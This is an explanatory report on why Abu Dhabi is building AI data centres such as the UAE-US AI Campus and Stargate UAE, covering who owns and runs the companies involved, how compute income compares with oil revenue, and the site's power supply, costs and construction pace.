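# Why Abu Dhabi wants to become an AI compute power

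## Who is building AI compute in the UAE, and how did the policy begin?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates on the Persian Gulf. Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest, has tried since about 2023 to become one of the main places in the world where companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Its firms are building data centres for American technology companies, its funds have bought stakes in American AI developers, and its officials have negotiated with the US government for chips. The main project is a data centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, which the UAE and US presidents unveiled in May 2025 as the largest outside the United States.

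An AI policy "of the UAE" may come from the federal cabinet or from Abu Dhabi alone, and its funding differs accordingly. Each of the seven emirates has its own budget and companies, and under the constitution each owns the oil and gas beneath it. Most of the country's oil lies in Abu Dhabi, which also has the largest sovereign wealth funds of any emirate. These are state-owned funds that invest public money, in Abu Dhabi's case largely from oil. The federal government has a cabinet and ministries above the seven emirates. By custom the ruler of Abu Dhabi, now Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is president, and the ruler of Dubai, now Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, is prime minister.

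Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, connected by the thousand in data centres. The chips use so much electricity that the industry measures data centres in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW) rather than floor space. Researchers from CSIS, a Washington think tank, visited the UAE in late 2024. Their paper, *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, reports that executives described a 100 MW data centre planned there for Microsoft, enough for roughly 50,000 to 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that ratio, 1 GW would power half a million or more. A site that opens now would hold fewer chips because newer ones each draw more power, though they do far more work with it. Training a large model requires a great many chips at once, often for months. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users,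 can be spread over many sites. Microsoft's new centres were intended for inference.

### The federal policy of 2017

In October 2017 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid appointed Omar Al Olama, a 27-year-old from Dubai who had worked in the prime minister's office, as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, a post no other country had. The federal government launched an AI strategy the same month. The official summary, *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, is almost entirely about public services. It covers nine sectors and gives most of them a practical goal, such as fewer accidents in transport, less chronic disease in health, lower costs in education, and more trees in the environment. Its five themes are an AI council, workshops for government bodies, staff training, the delivery of all services through AI, and a law on safe use.

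A fuller document followed. The OECD's policy record, *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025), traces its vision to the October 2017 announcement, but the text of the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* dates from about the end of 2018, since it mentions courses starting in the last quarter of that year and plans for a summit in 2019. The cabinet then approved it. According to Gulf News' *Cabinet clears 10-year artificial intelligence strategy*, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid described its purpose as making AI part of business, daily life and government services. It has eight objectives:

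1. Build a reputation as a destination for AI.
2. Make priority sectors more competitive by deploying AI in them.
3. Develop a supportive environment for AI companies.
4. Adopt AI in government services.
5. Attract and train people for the jobs that AI creates.
6. Bring leading researchers to work with industry.
7. Provide the data and supporting infrastructure for a test bed.
8. Ensure strong governance and effective regulation.

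Objectives 2 and 4 are about using AI in energy, logistics, tourism, healthcare, cybersecurity and the civil service. Four others aim to bring in or train the companies, workers and researchers who would build and apply it, and the eighth concerns rules. The seventh covers infrastructure for data, which the strategy calls "the oil of the future". The government wanted to open more of its datasets (it had released 537, against more than 10,000 in Canada), put them in a common format and keep them in a secure store. As an example of such a store, it cited an Australian service that lets researchers work on hospital records.

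The strategy does not discuss chips, data centres or the ownership of computing power. The closest it comes is to mention pilot projects with quantum computers and a council whose tasks include finding out what infrastructure government AI would need. Its headline economic figure, a possible gain of AED 335 billion, is an estimate of what automation could add to existing industries. It proposes using AI to help run oilfields and power grids, but does not consider using the country's energy to run other people's AI. The exports it foresees are AI products developed in the UAE. This was not unusual in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, when few governments thought of compute as a national asset.

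### Abu Dhabi's turn to compute

G42, the company that now leads the country's data centre projects, started in Abu Dhabi in 2018 as a developer of AI applications. It entered the data centre business in 2020, when Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, transferred Khazna to it and took a stake in G42. Khazna was then a small operator with three data centres and a combined 40 MW. The next year, G42 and the state telecoms company e& agreed to merge their sites under Khazna, which gave it 12 facilities and a projected 300 MW.

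These were mostly ordinary data centres. The move into AI compute proper began in July 2023, when G42 agreed to deploy supercomputers made by Cerebras, a Californian chip company. By April 2024 two clusters of the resulting network, Condor Galaxy, were running, according to the UAE Embassy's *Forging the Future of AI Together* (2024), and G42 had used the network to train Jais, an Arabic language model. At least one of G42's Cerebras clusters was in California, as CSIS noted, so some of the first large-scale AI compute that Abu Dhabi controlled was in the United States.

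Formal policy followed in January 2024, when Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, as ruler of Abu Dhabi, issued a law creating the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC). According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues law establishing Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, the council would handle policy on AI research, infrastructure and investments in Abu Dhabi. Seven weeks later, the council announced MGX, an investment company with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. G42's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* lists three fields for MGX: AI infrastructure, with data centres named first; semiconductors, including chip design and manufacture; and AI models and applications. The federal strategy had covered only the last of these. By April, the UAE embassy in Washington was describing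 the country as moving "from commodities to 'compute'".

G42 already wanted much more capacity than was under construction. After the late 2024 visit, CSIS reported that the company wanted 10 to 100 times the capacity in its Microsoft agreement. That would be between 1.6 and 16 GW if the baseline is the three centres that executives described to the researchers, which total 160 MW.

On 15 May 2025, Sheikh Mohamed and President Donald Trump unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a plan for 5 GW of data centres on ten square miles, powered by nuclear, solar and gas, with a first phase of 1 GW. G42 would build the site and operate it with several US companies. The planned 5 GW is 125 times the capacity Khazna had when G42 acquired it.

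Stargate UAE followed a week later and takes up that first gigawatt. Khazna is building it, and G42's partners on the project are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI said it expected the first 200 MW to go live in 2026. The deal also committed the UAE to invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States.

Under the May announcement, access to the campus is limited to "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, that run cloud computing on the largest scale. Emirati users can still buy services from all of these providers, but Abu Dhabi is acting mainly as builder and host, and much of the computing power on its territory will be for American companies to use or rent out.

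### Who owns and runs the companies

| Body | Role | Owners | Chair and chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala | Sovereign wealth fund, about $330 billion in assets in 2024 | Government of Abu Dhabi | Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed; Khaldoon Al Mubarak |
| MGX | AI investment firm | Abu Dhabi state, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners | Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed; Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi |
| G42 | AI company, builder of the campus | Privately held. Sheikh Tahnoun is reportedly the controlling shareholder; Mubadala, Microsoft and the US firm Silver Lake have bought stakes | Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed; Peng Xiao |
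| Khazna | Data centre developer and operator | G42, with 60% until 2025; e& announced in February that year that it would sell its 40% to G42, Silver Lake and MGX | Run as a G42 subsidiary |

Sheikh Mansour and Sheikh Tahnoun are brothers of the president. Sheikh Tahnoun's two chairmanships are unusual because of his other posts. He is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and the UAE's national security adviser, and in June 2026 he led a meeting that reviewed the results of the emirate's biggest funds (The National, *Abu Dhabi reviews performance of sovereign wealth funds amid global economic shifts*, 2026). He also chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, another of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, whose board he led at a meeting in November 2026 (Al-Ittihad, *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثاني لمجلس إدارة جهاز أبوظبي للاستثمار*, 2026).

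He does this with a small circle of people. Of the six people the ruler named to the AIATC in 2024, four were Sheikh Tahnoun as chairman, Al Mubarak of Mubadala, Jassem Al Zaabi, who chairs the emirate's finance department, and Xiao of G42. The same four joined MGX's first board and sit on G42's board. So the people who wrote the policy also controlled the fund that would pay for it and the company that would build it. The council's membership may have changed since then. Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025) records that the ruler appointed new members in February 2025. Little has changed at MGX. The state news agency's account of its October 2026 board meeting, carried in Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026), names four people who attended alongside Sheikh Tahnoun, all of them G42 directors.

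The most obvious consequence is speed, because a project of this size normally needs government backing, investors and a contractor, and in Abu Dhabi much of the bargaining between them can happen within one group of people. The chairman has kept his position even though outsiders have bought in. Microsoft's president sits on G42's board, and Nagraj (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*, reported that MGX drew interest from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe for a $49 billion fund.

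Commercial and strategic motives also become hard to tell apart. A private developer builds a data centre if the rent covers the cost. A chairman who is also responsible for national security might accept a lower return if the data centre tied the United States more closely to his country's defence. Outsiders can't tell which motive led to the decision, so G42's willingness to build is good evidence that the state wants the campus but weak evidence that the campus will be profitable.

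American officials have reason to see G42's conduct as the state's. When CSIS researchers asked for proof that the UAE was breaking with China in AI, Emirati officials chiefly cited G42's sale of its Chinese holdings. G42's security ties also raise suspicion. According to the CSIS paper, G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter, a state-controlled firm dissolved after a 2019 scandal over hacking and the surveillance of journalists and activists.

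The policy also depends heavily on what Sheikh Tahnoun believes about AI. A foreign government official told CSIS that he expects AI to be able to do any human job soon, with revolutionary effects on the economy and national security. This account is second-hand, and CSIS noted that he had made no public statement on the matter.

### One policy or two?

Emirati diplomats present all this as a single story. The UAE Embassy's 2024 paper begins with the minister's appointment, then covers MGX under the heading of a "whole-of-government effort", and devotes most of its remaining pages to G42's American partnerships. That story has some basis, since one of the 2017 aims was to be first in AI investment, and officials who spoke to CSIS still measured their economic goals against the 2031 date.

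Abu Dhabi's AI policy seems to have begun separately from the federal one. The federal cabinet, under Dubai's ruler, appointed the AI minister, Al Olama, and issued the national strategy. An Abu Dhabi law created the AIATC and gave it powers over AI in the emirate, and Al Olama was not among its first members. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's announcement linked the council to the emirate's own strategy and did not mention the national one. MGX's founding statement refers back to Mubadala's investment in the American chip designer AMD and its creation of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries in 2009, eight years before the UAE had an AI minister.

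Abu Dhabi's investment drive is best understood as a new decision, which the emirate's leadership made around 2023 and put into law in January 2024. The federal policy had helped by giving the country a reputation in AI and a minister to represent it abroad. But it contained no plan to own or sell compute, and few of the reasons for the 5 GW campus come from it.

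## Why does an oil state want to sell computing power?

The economic case for the campus starts with the UAE's dependence on oil. According to a CSIS paper, the government sees AI as a critical chance to diversify before a post-oil future. How urgently it needs to diversify depends on how one measures that dependence.

### How much still comes from oil and gas

The UAE has already diversified a good deal, measured by output. *United Arab Emirates Selected Issues* (Kirabaeva, Marcaletti and colleagues, 2025), from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), shows that the share of GDP from outside oil and gas rose from 71% in 2010 to 75.5% in 2024. *UAE economy grew in first half of 2026* (Cabral, 2026) puts it at 79% for the first half of 2026. Part of the latest rise may come from weak oil output during the Iran war rather than from new business. Official figures in *اقتصاد الإمارات يصل إلى 961.9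 مليار درهم خلال النصف الأول* (Al Bayan, 2026) put non-oil growth at only 1.8%, against 5% in 2024. Abu Dhabi depends on oil much more than the country as a whole. Its statistics centre put the non-oil share of the emirate's output at 54.7% in 2024.

Exports and public revenue look less diversified. The figures below are for the whole UAE in 2024 and come from the IMF's *United Arab Emirates 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025). The shares are calculated from those figures. Re-exports are goods that traders import and then send to other countries.

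| Measure | Oil and gas | Total | Oil and gas share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods exports, with re-exports | $122.4 billion | $466.5 billion | 26% |
| Goods exports, without re-exports | $122.4 billion | $264.5 billion | 46% |
| Public revenue, all levels of government | AED 299.8 billion | AED 564.4 billion | 53% |

Oil and gas make up about a quarter of the UAE's GDP but more than half of its government revenue. The governments are in no immediate financial trouble. The IMF calculated that the budget would have balanced in 2024 at an oil price of $48 a barrel, and the average export price that year was about $80. But without oil revenue, the budget would have had a deficit of about 17% of non-oil GDP, not counting interest payments or the sovereign wealth funds' investment income.

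Over the long run, electric vehicles and climate policy should reduce demand for oil, though forecasters disagree about when. In the shorter run, the danger is lower prices. Before the war, the IMF projected that UAE oil production would rise about 40% between 2024 and 2030, while government revenue from oil and gas would fall 15%, to AED 255 billion.

### Compute as the next export

The UAE has plenty of energy, but electricity is hard to sell to distant countries. A data centre can use that electricity locally to run AI models, whose output can be sent anywhere by cable. Companies often price this output by the token, a small unit of the text or data that a model reads or produces. *Abu Dhabi's G42 to build 'agent factory' to manage self-running AI systems* (Essaid, 2026) reports that G42 compares its computing sites to "AI token factories" and plans a centre able to produce up to 100 trillion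 tokens a day.

Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, has made the case for selling computing power most often. *UAE a global leader in artificial intelligence, says G42 CEO* (Reddy, 2026) summarises a January 2026 interview in which he said that only a handful of large companies would keep investing heavily in computing for training, while demand for inference "already far outstrips supply". He also said Abu Dhabi could serve nearly four billion people with little delay, in markets from Singapore to Milan. On 26 October 2026 he told a conference in Dubai that the UAE had a chance to reinvent itself as an exporter of intelligence rather than energy, according to *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026). *Group 42 and OpenAI Executives Chart U.S.-U.A.E. AI/Tech Relationship at GITEX*, the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's summary of a trade-show event,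 uses nearly the same phrase.

Analysts outside the country have made a similar argument. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the importance of compute in this century to that of oil in the last. It thinks the Gulf states together could take 5–10% of new AI chip deployments worldwide over the next decade, with customers in emerging markets that cannot build enough compute of their own. i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026) adds that the UAE is trying only to build the infrastructure for the most advanced models and chips, not to rival the United States in developing them.

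Xiao has a commercial interest in his export plan, which is still a vision. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) points out that the government has no official target for replacing energy exports with AI exports, and that G42's announcement of the campus gives no revenue forecast and names no overseas customers. The four billion figure is the number of people within reach of a fast connection.

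The comparison with oil also has a weak point. Oil is very profitable for the UAE because the country already owns it and can extract it for far less than the selling price. But the UAE has to buy AI chips at the market price and replace them every few years, and other countries can buy the same chips.

### What do the 2031 targets measure?

Senior government strategists told CSIS that the UAE wants 20% of its non-oil GDP to come from AI by 2031. CSIS also cites the national strategy's projection that AI will add AED 335 billion ($91 billion) to the economy.

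The strategy's figure of AED 335 billion doesn't obviously match 20 per cent of non-oil GDP. The IMF's projections, which end in 2030, imply non-oil GDP of about AED 2,300 billion that year. Twenty per cent of that is roughly AED 460 billion, and AED 335 billion is only 14 per cent. The strategy's figure is closer to a fifth of non-oil GDP in 2024, which was about AED 1,580 billion.

They may also measure different things. The strategy's figure covers automation, so a bank that processes loans faster would contribute to it, and very little of it depends on data centres. A share of GDP "from AI" could mean the same thing, the revenue of AI companies, or both. The government could easily reach 20% if it counted the whole output of any business that uses AI, but if it counted only the AI industry, that industry would have to be about twice the size of today's manufacturing sector, which Kirabaeva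 and colleagues put at 9.4% of GDP.

The automation estimate looks high next to the research that the IMF economists cite. Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity in the United States by about 0.7% over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel's middle estimate is 6.8%. Both estimates may be too low because they predate the much more capable models of 2026, but the strategy's figure is about double the higher one.

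GDP also includes production by foreign-owned businesses inside a country. If an American company runs servers in Abu Dhabi, most of its revenue there could count towards the 20%, even if all the profit goes back to the United States.

### A calculation: compute income against oil income

This is a rough calculation, not a forecast. It bases the rent on a contract between OpenAI and Oracle, two of the partners in Stargate UAE. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would pay Oracle about $300 billion over roughly five years for computing power that needs 4.5 GW. That is about $13.3 billion a year per gigawatt.

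The calculation uses the CSIS ratio of 50,000 to 60,000 H100s per 100 MW. The paper's account of xAI's purchases implies a price of about $60,000 per chip, which probably includes servers and networking. At that price, a gigawatt would need $30–36 billion of imported hardware, which the calculation spreads over an assumed life of five years. The last row assumes that the Emirati side owns only the buildings and leases them at $150 per kilowatt a month, and that tenants pay for power.

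| Per year | 1 GW | 5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for the computing power | $13.3 billion | $67 billion |
| Rent as a share of 2024 oil and gas exports | 11% | 54% |
| Cost of imported chips | $6–7 billion | $30–36 billion |
| Left for power, staff, buildings, finance and profit | $6–7 billion | $31–37 billion |
| Lease income if tenants own the chips | $1.8 billion | $9 billion |

On these figures, the UAE would need to rent out more than 9 GW of capacity to match the $122.4 billion it earned from oil and gas exports in 2024. The planned campus would bring in about half as much, which would still be a very large new industry.

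The UAE would keep a much smaller share of the money from compute than from oil and gas, though. In 2024 its governments collected about $82 billion from oil and gas, equal to two-thirds of the value of the exports. With compute, around half of the rent goes abroad to pay for chips. The rest goes to whoever owns and runs the chips. EconoTimes reports that G42 is building Stargate UAE for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. If those companies also own the chips, the Emirati side is a landlord and would collect perhaps $9 billion a year from the full 5 GW, or 7% of what oil and gas exports earn. G42 could earn more by owning the chips and selling tokens itself. Each dollar it charged per million tokens would bring in $36.5 billion a year from the 100-trillion-token centre, if it sold everything the centre could produce.

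The campus is therefore too small to replace oil unless Emirati firms own much more of the business than just the buildings. MGX's stakes in American AI companies are one way to get a larger share.

### Does leaving OPEC fit the plan?

On 1 May 2026 the UAE left OPEC, the group of oil exporters that limits its members' production to support the price. The country can now pump as much as its fields and export routes allow. OPEC's quotas had affected its output. The IMF attributed the growth in Emirati production in 2025 to a higher quota and the reversal of earlier cuts.

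Abu Dhabi had just freed itself to sell more oil, even though it was preparing for life after oil. It may intend to use the extra income to pay for AI. At $66 a barrel, the price the IMF projected for 2026 before the war, an additional million barrels a day would earn about $24 billion a year. In 15 to 18 months, that would buy the chips for a gigawatt of computing capacity. Selling quickly also makes sense for a country that expects demand to fall, because oil left in the ground may be worth less later. The government's budget balances at an oil price well below $66, so it could invest much of the extra income.

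Another reading is that oil is still the real plan and AI gets the publicity. A million barrels of oil a day would bring in nearly twice the gross rent from a gigawatt of compute, without any imported chips. Even while the UAE was still a member of OPEC, the IMF expected its production to reach 4.1 million barrels a day by 2030. In July 2026, IMF staff forecast a strong recovery in 2027 as regional tensions ease and oil production rises, Nukta reported. The IMF's earlier projections show oil and gas falling to about a third of public revenue by 2030, but that is because other revenue doubles, helped by a corporate tax.

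The second reading fits the next several years better. Oil will bring in most of the money, and the exit would have made commercial sense even if the UAE had no interest in AI. But the first reading could also be true, because a government that wanted to build 5 GW of data centres and buy into AI companies would want as much oil income as it could get. A cut in AI spending while oil income was rising would be evidence against the first reading.

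### Reasons other than income

Influence abroad is one motive that G42 discusses openly. In January 2026 it unveiled what it calls a digital embassy, in partnership with Microsoft. Essaid describes an arrangement in which a country without the power or money for its own data centres would use G42's infrastructure and keep authority over its data, policies and regulation. A government that ran its hospitals or tax office on that infrastructure would find it hard to fall out with Abu Dhabi. Xiao linked influence to sales in January, when he argued against a pause in AI development and warned that if "our technology" did not reach markets first, "we risk losing influence and market share". He also admitted that near-term returns in Africa were a challenge and called G42's projects there long-term bets, as Reddy reports. Selling tokens is probably not G42's only aim in Africa, since it could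 have started in richer markets.

The UAE also wants control over the AI it uses, and it plans to use a lot. Abu Dhabi plans to spend AED 13 billion on digital infrastructure, more than 200 AI services and a "sovereign cloud", meaning computing under the government's own control, according to Kirabaeva and colleagues. The emirate wants to be the first fully "AI-native" government by 2027. In April 2026, the UAE government set a goal of using AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years. Domestic computing makes it harder for a foreign provider to cut off services like these, but the protection is only partial because the chips still come from the United States. This motive can't explain 5 GW, because public services for a country of 11 million people need only a fraction of that.

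Abu Dhabi's leaders may also expect AI to match human abilities soon. The foreign official who described Sheikh Tahnoun's views to CSIS also said that several UAE leaders are "true believers" in artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals or exceeds people at almost all mental work. This claim, too, is second-hand and rests on that one unnamed person, but CSIS found it plausible enough to write of "a real conviction" behind the investments. Sheikh Tahnoun has also met repeatedly with the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, though anyone doing business on this scale would do the same.

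If the claim is true, the calculation above leaves out most of what he cares about. Someone who expects AI to do any job within a few years would expect all other production to depend on compute, and might want as much of it as possible in their own country at almost any rent.

### Jobs, talent, suppliers and empty data centres

The campus will employ few people once it is finished. Xiao said in January that more than 7,000 construction workers were on the site around the clock, but most of those jobs will end when construction does. Supporters expect businesses that use AI to create jobs. They might, but those businesses could rent computing from anywhere, so this is a better argument for adopting AI than for hosting it.

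The shortage of skilled people is a more serious problem for the larger ambitions. According to LinkedIn data cited by Kirabaeva and colleagues, AI skills are 0.725 times as common in the UAE as the global average for the same occupations. The number of AI workers in the country has grown since 2016, and the UAE has opened an AI university and begun a programme to train a million government employees. The Middle East Institute suggests that the Gulf states also recruit from neighbours such as Egypt and Jordan. Hosting other companies' models takes far fewer specialists than developing rival ones, so the shortage shouldn't stop the campus. But it makes moving from leasing buildings into the more profitable parts of the business harder for Emirati firms.

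Abu Dhabi does not yet have a good solution to its dependence on foreign suppliers. Xiao told his interviewer that G42 had licences for chips from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras. Having three suppliers protects G42 against trouble at any one of them, but all three are American and need the US government to approve their exports.

Chips lose value whether or not anyone rents them, so idle capacity could be very expensive. In the calculation above, a gigawatt rented out half the time would earn $6.7 billion a year, only about enough to pay for the chips. G42 says customers are already waiting. It also plans to build in steps, adding 200 to 500 MW a quarter, and could stop if demand weakened. Long leases would protect it further, because tenants would owe rent even on empty halls. But under such a lease Abu Dhabi would receive the landlord's $1.8 billion per gigawatt, and the American companies would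 keep most of the gains if demand turned out as Xiao expects.

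## Do energy, money and location give Abu Dhabi an advantage?

CSIS researchers say American AI companies are drawn to the UAE by abundant energy, rapid construction and close connections to the Middle East and the Global South. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, adds cheap capital. Neighbours can make much the same case. In *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (Arab News, 2026), the head of DataVolt, a data centre developer in Riyadh, says his company's plans are based on energy, connectivity and geography. He expects Saudi Arabia to become one of the largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years. So even if these factors give Abu Dhabi an advantage over Virginia, they may not give it one over Riyadh.

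### Where would the electricity come from?

The campus will use nuclear, solar and gas power, but when the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the project, it did not say how much of the power each source would supply. Gas generates roughly two-thirds of the UAE's electricity. Most of the rest comes from solar farms and from Barakah, a nuclear plant on Abu Dhabi's coast whose four reactors produce about 40 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 40 billion kilowatt-hours, a year.

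The UAE as a whole used about 173 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to a Wood Mackenzie estimate cited in a vendor's press release, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (IT Business Net, 2026). The vendor assumes that cooling and other overheads add 18% to the electricity the chips use. The table shows consumption at full power all year.

| Capacity | Without overhead | With 18% overhead | Share of 2025 demand |
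|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 1.8 TWh | 2.1 TWh | about 1% |
| 1 GW | 8.8 TWh | 10.3 TWh | 5–6% |
| 5 GW | 43.8 TWh | 51.7 TWh | 25–30% |

Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, put the full campus at a quarter of current electricity demand. That figure fits if the 5 GW already includes cooling. Even with cooling included, the campus would use more electricity than Barakah produces if it ran constantly at full power. Real sites don't, but at 70% the campus would still need 31 to 36 TWh a year.

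It is unclear whether planners have provided for this. In March 2026 Wood Mackenzie forecast that all the data centres in the UAE would use just over 6 TWh in 2030. IT Business Net reports that EWEC, the company that buys Abu Dhabi's power and water, has planned around a similar figure. Stargate UAE alone could use more than that. The forecast covers the kind of space that banks and telecoms companies rent, so it may leave out the campus.

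The amount of spare power varies by season. Emiratis use much less air conditioning in winter, so power stations that would otherwise stand idle could run much of the campus. Supplying it would be harder on August nights, when air conditioners are still running but solar farms generate nothing.

New reactors would come too late to help this decade, as Barakah took about 12 years from first concrete to fourth reactor. Solar is quicker to build. In January 2025 EWEC and Masdar, a state-owned renewable energy company, announced a project to supply a steady 1 GW from 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries. They expect it to cost about $6 billion and be finished in 2027. The project needs about five times as much panel capacity as the power it supplies because the panels work only in daylight, when they must also charge the batteries. Running all 5 GW this way would take about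 26 GW of panels, far more than the country has now.

Gas would probably fill the gap, but the UAE does not produce enough to meet its own demand. Before the war it imported about 2 billion cubic feet a day by pipeline from Qatar, more than a quarter of what it burned. Efficient gas plants would need roughly another 0.8 billion cubic feet a day to run the full campus. Qatar shares its main gas field with Iran, so a conflict in the Gulf could threaten the campus's fuel as well as its buildings.

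### Is the power cheap enough to matter?

Electricity for data centres costs about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in Abu Dhabi and 11 cents in Dubai. These estimates come from a Gulf Data Centre Association report, summarised in Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026). American industrial customers paid about 8 cents on average in 2024, and those in Texas paid closer to 6. Large data centres can often negotiate near-industrial rates. On these figures, Abu Dhabi is about a cent cheaper than the American average and no cheaper than Texas.

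Suppose the gap in electricity prices were 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is generous. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 TWh, so the saving would be about $263 million. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's tracker of large data centres, puts the cost of the full gigawatt at $37.9 billion. Spread over an assumed five years, that is about $7.6 billion a year, and the saving on power is 3.5% of it. Even free electricity would save only about $720 million a year at Abu Dhabi's price, less than a tenth of the site's yearly cost.

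The desert heat offsets a little of the saving. The vendor's 18% is a design figure, not a measurement, and Epoch AI lists the cooling system at Stargate UAE as unknown. The best sites in milder climates need about 10%. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference would cost about $49 million a year for each gigawatt. Liquid cooling helps because the newest chips can use coolant that is warmer than the chilled air older servers relied on.

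The state may be paying for Abu Dhabi's cheap power. The government regulates tariffs, and state companies own much of the supply. If those companies sell electricity to a data centre for less than the gas could have earned elsewhere, the difference is a subsidy, and all the emirate gains from it is having the data centre there.

Getting power early is worth far more than getting it cheaply. At the price in OpenAI's contract with Oracle, a gigawatt of computing power rents for about $13.3 billion a year, so a year of the 3-cent saving equals about one week's rent. A developer who has not yet paid for the chips loses less by waiting, but even if half the rent goes on hardware, a year's saving covers only about two weeks of delay.

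Patel and colleagues argue that US grids are reaching their physical limits just as the Gulf becomes available. That gives Abu Dhabi an opening, because it can approve and connect a site quickly. But developers who are willing to build their own power plants can get around grid limits in the US. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its first Memphis data centre in about four months by bringing in its own gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection.

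### How fast is the campus going up?

In November 2026 the UAE had 475.8 MW of data centres of all kinds in operation at 26 sites, 45% of the Gulf total, according to the report in Al Bayan. Stargate UAE does not seem to have been running yet. Epoch AI listed it at 0 MW on 18 November and expected the first two buildings, with 200 MW, to start operating in December. The zero is an estimate, because Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old, but the Gulf association also expected the first phase to open in the last quarter of the year.

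Emirati officials have given two figures for the campus's capacity in 2026. Al Otaiba (2025), the ambassador in Washington, said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* that it would have 200 MW that year. In June 2026, the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026) gave a figure of 500 MW by the end of the year. The embassy's undated page, *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, also gives 500 MW.

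The embassy may have counted buildings for other tenants on the same campus. Even so, 500 MW looks very unlikely. The Gulf association found only 416.5 MW under construction in the whole country in November, and some of that was in other emirates. The newer evidence points to 200 MW, somewhat later than planned. Kamel (2025) reported in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* that Al Mubarak of Mubadala had told a conference the first phase would be ready in the third quarter.

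If the buildings open in December, they will have taken about 18 months from the clearing of the land, which is quick. Khazna's other work has gone more slowly. In October 2025 one of its executives described a capacity of 650 MW, but only about 250 MW of this was running and the other 400 MW was under construction (Zawya, 2025). Thirteen months later the company had 286 MW running, an increase of less than 40 MW, and 360 MW under construction. Its 100 MW project in Ajman, one of the smaller emirates, fell more than a year behind, according to Epoch AI. The Gulf association blames regional disruption for the few openings across the Gulf in 2026, so the war may explain much of Khazna's slow progress.

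The rest of Stargate UAE is further off. In October 2025 G42 expected to finish the full gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Epoch AI's median estimate is earlier, January 2028, although its last image showed no clear work on any building beyond the first two. The planned pace after the first phase is 250 MW a quarter, near the low end of G42's range, according to the report in Al Bayan. Each quarter's addition would nearly match the capacity Khazna has in operation today.

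A shortage of chips can delay a site even when it has power. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. According to Al Mubarak, the UAE then had "a couple of thousand". A system of 72 GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so 35,000 would need about 68 megawatts, a third of the first phase's power. The UAE Embassy reports that the first shipment had arrived by May 2026.

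### What does Abu Dhabi's money buy?

Published cost estimates for the first gigawatt range from $8–10 billion in Analysys Mason's *Accelerated investment in AI data centres in the GCC region* to $30 billion from Reuters and $37.9 billion from Epoch AI. The lowest figure probably covers the buildings and their power and cooling equipment but not the chips. If so, the full 5 GW would cost $40–50 billion without chips and, at Epoch AI's figure, about $190 billion with them.

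MGX's first fund has $49 billion in commitments, but MGX won't spend all of it in Abu Dhabi, because the fund invests worldwide and part of the money comes from outsiders who want a commercial return. The full amount would pay for the buildings on the whole campus, or for a little more than one fully equipped gigawatt of computing capacity. Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips at Stargate UAE, which would make the Emirati side more than a landlord but also give it much more to lose.

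Cheap capital is a bigger advantage than cheap power. On a site that costs $37.9 billion, each percentage point off the cost of finance saves up to $379 million a year, more than the generous 3-cent saving on electricity. Patel and colleagues think Gulf investors have a "huge advantage" here. They argue that the large American cloud companies have the cash, but that their finance chiefs resist speculative building. A state fund can wait longer than these companies, and longer than the smaller firms that rent out AI chips, which have weak credit and can lose a project to a single rise in interest rates.

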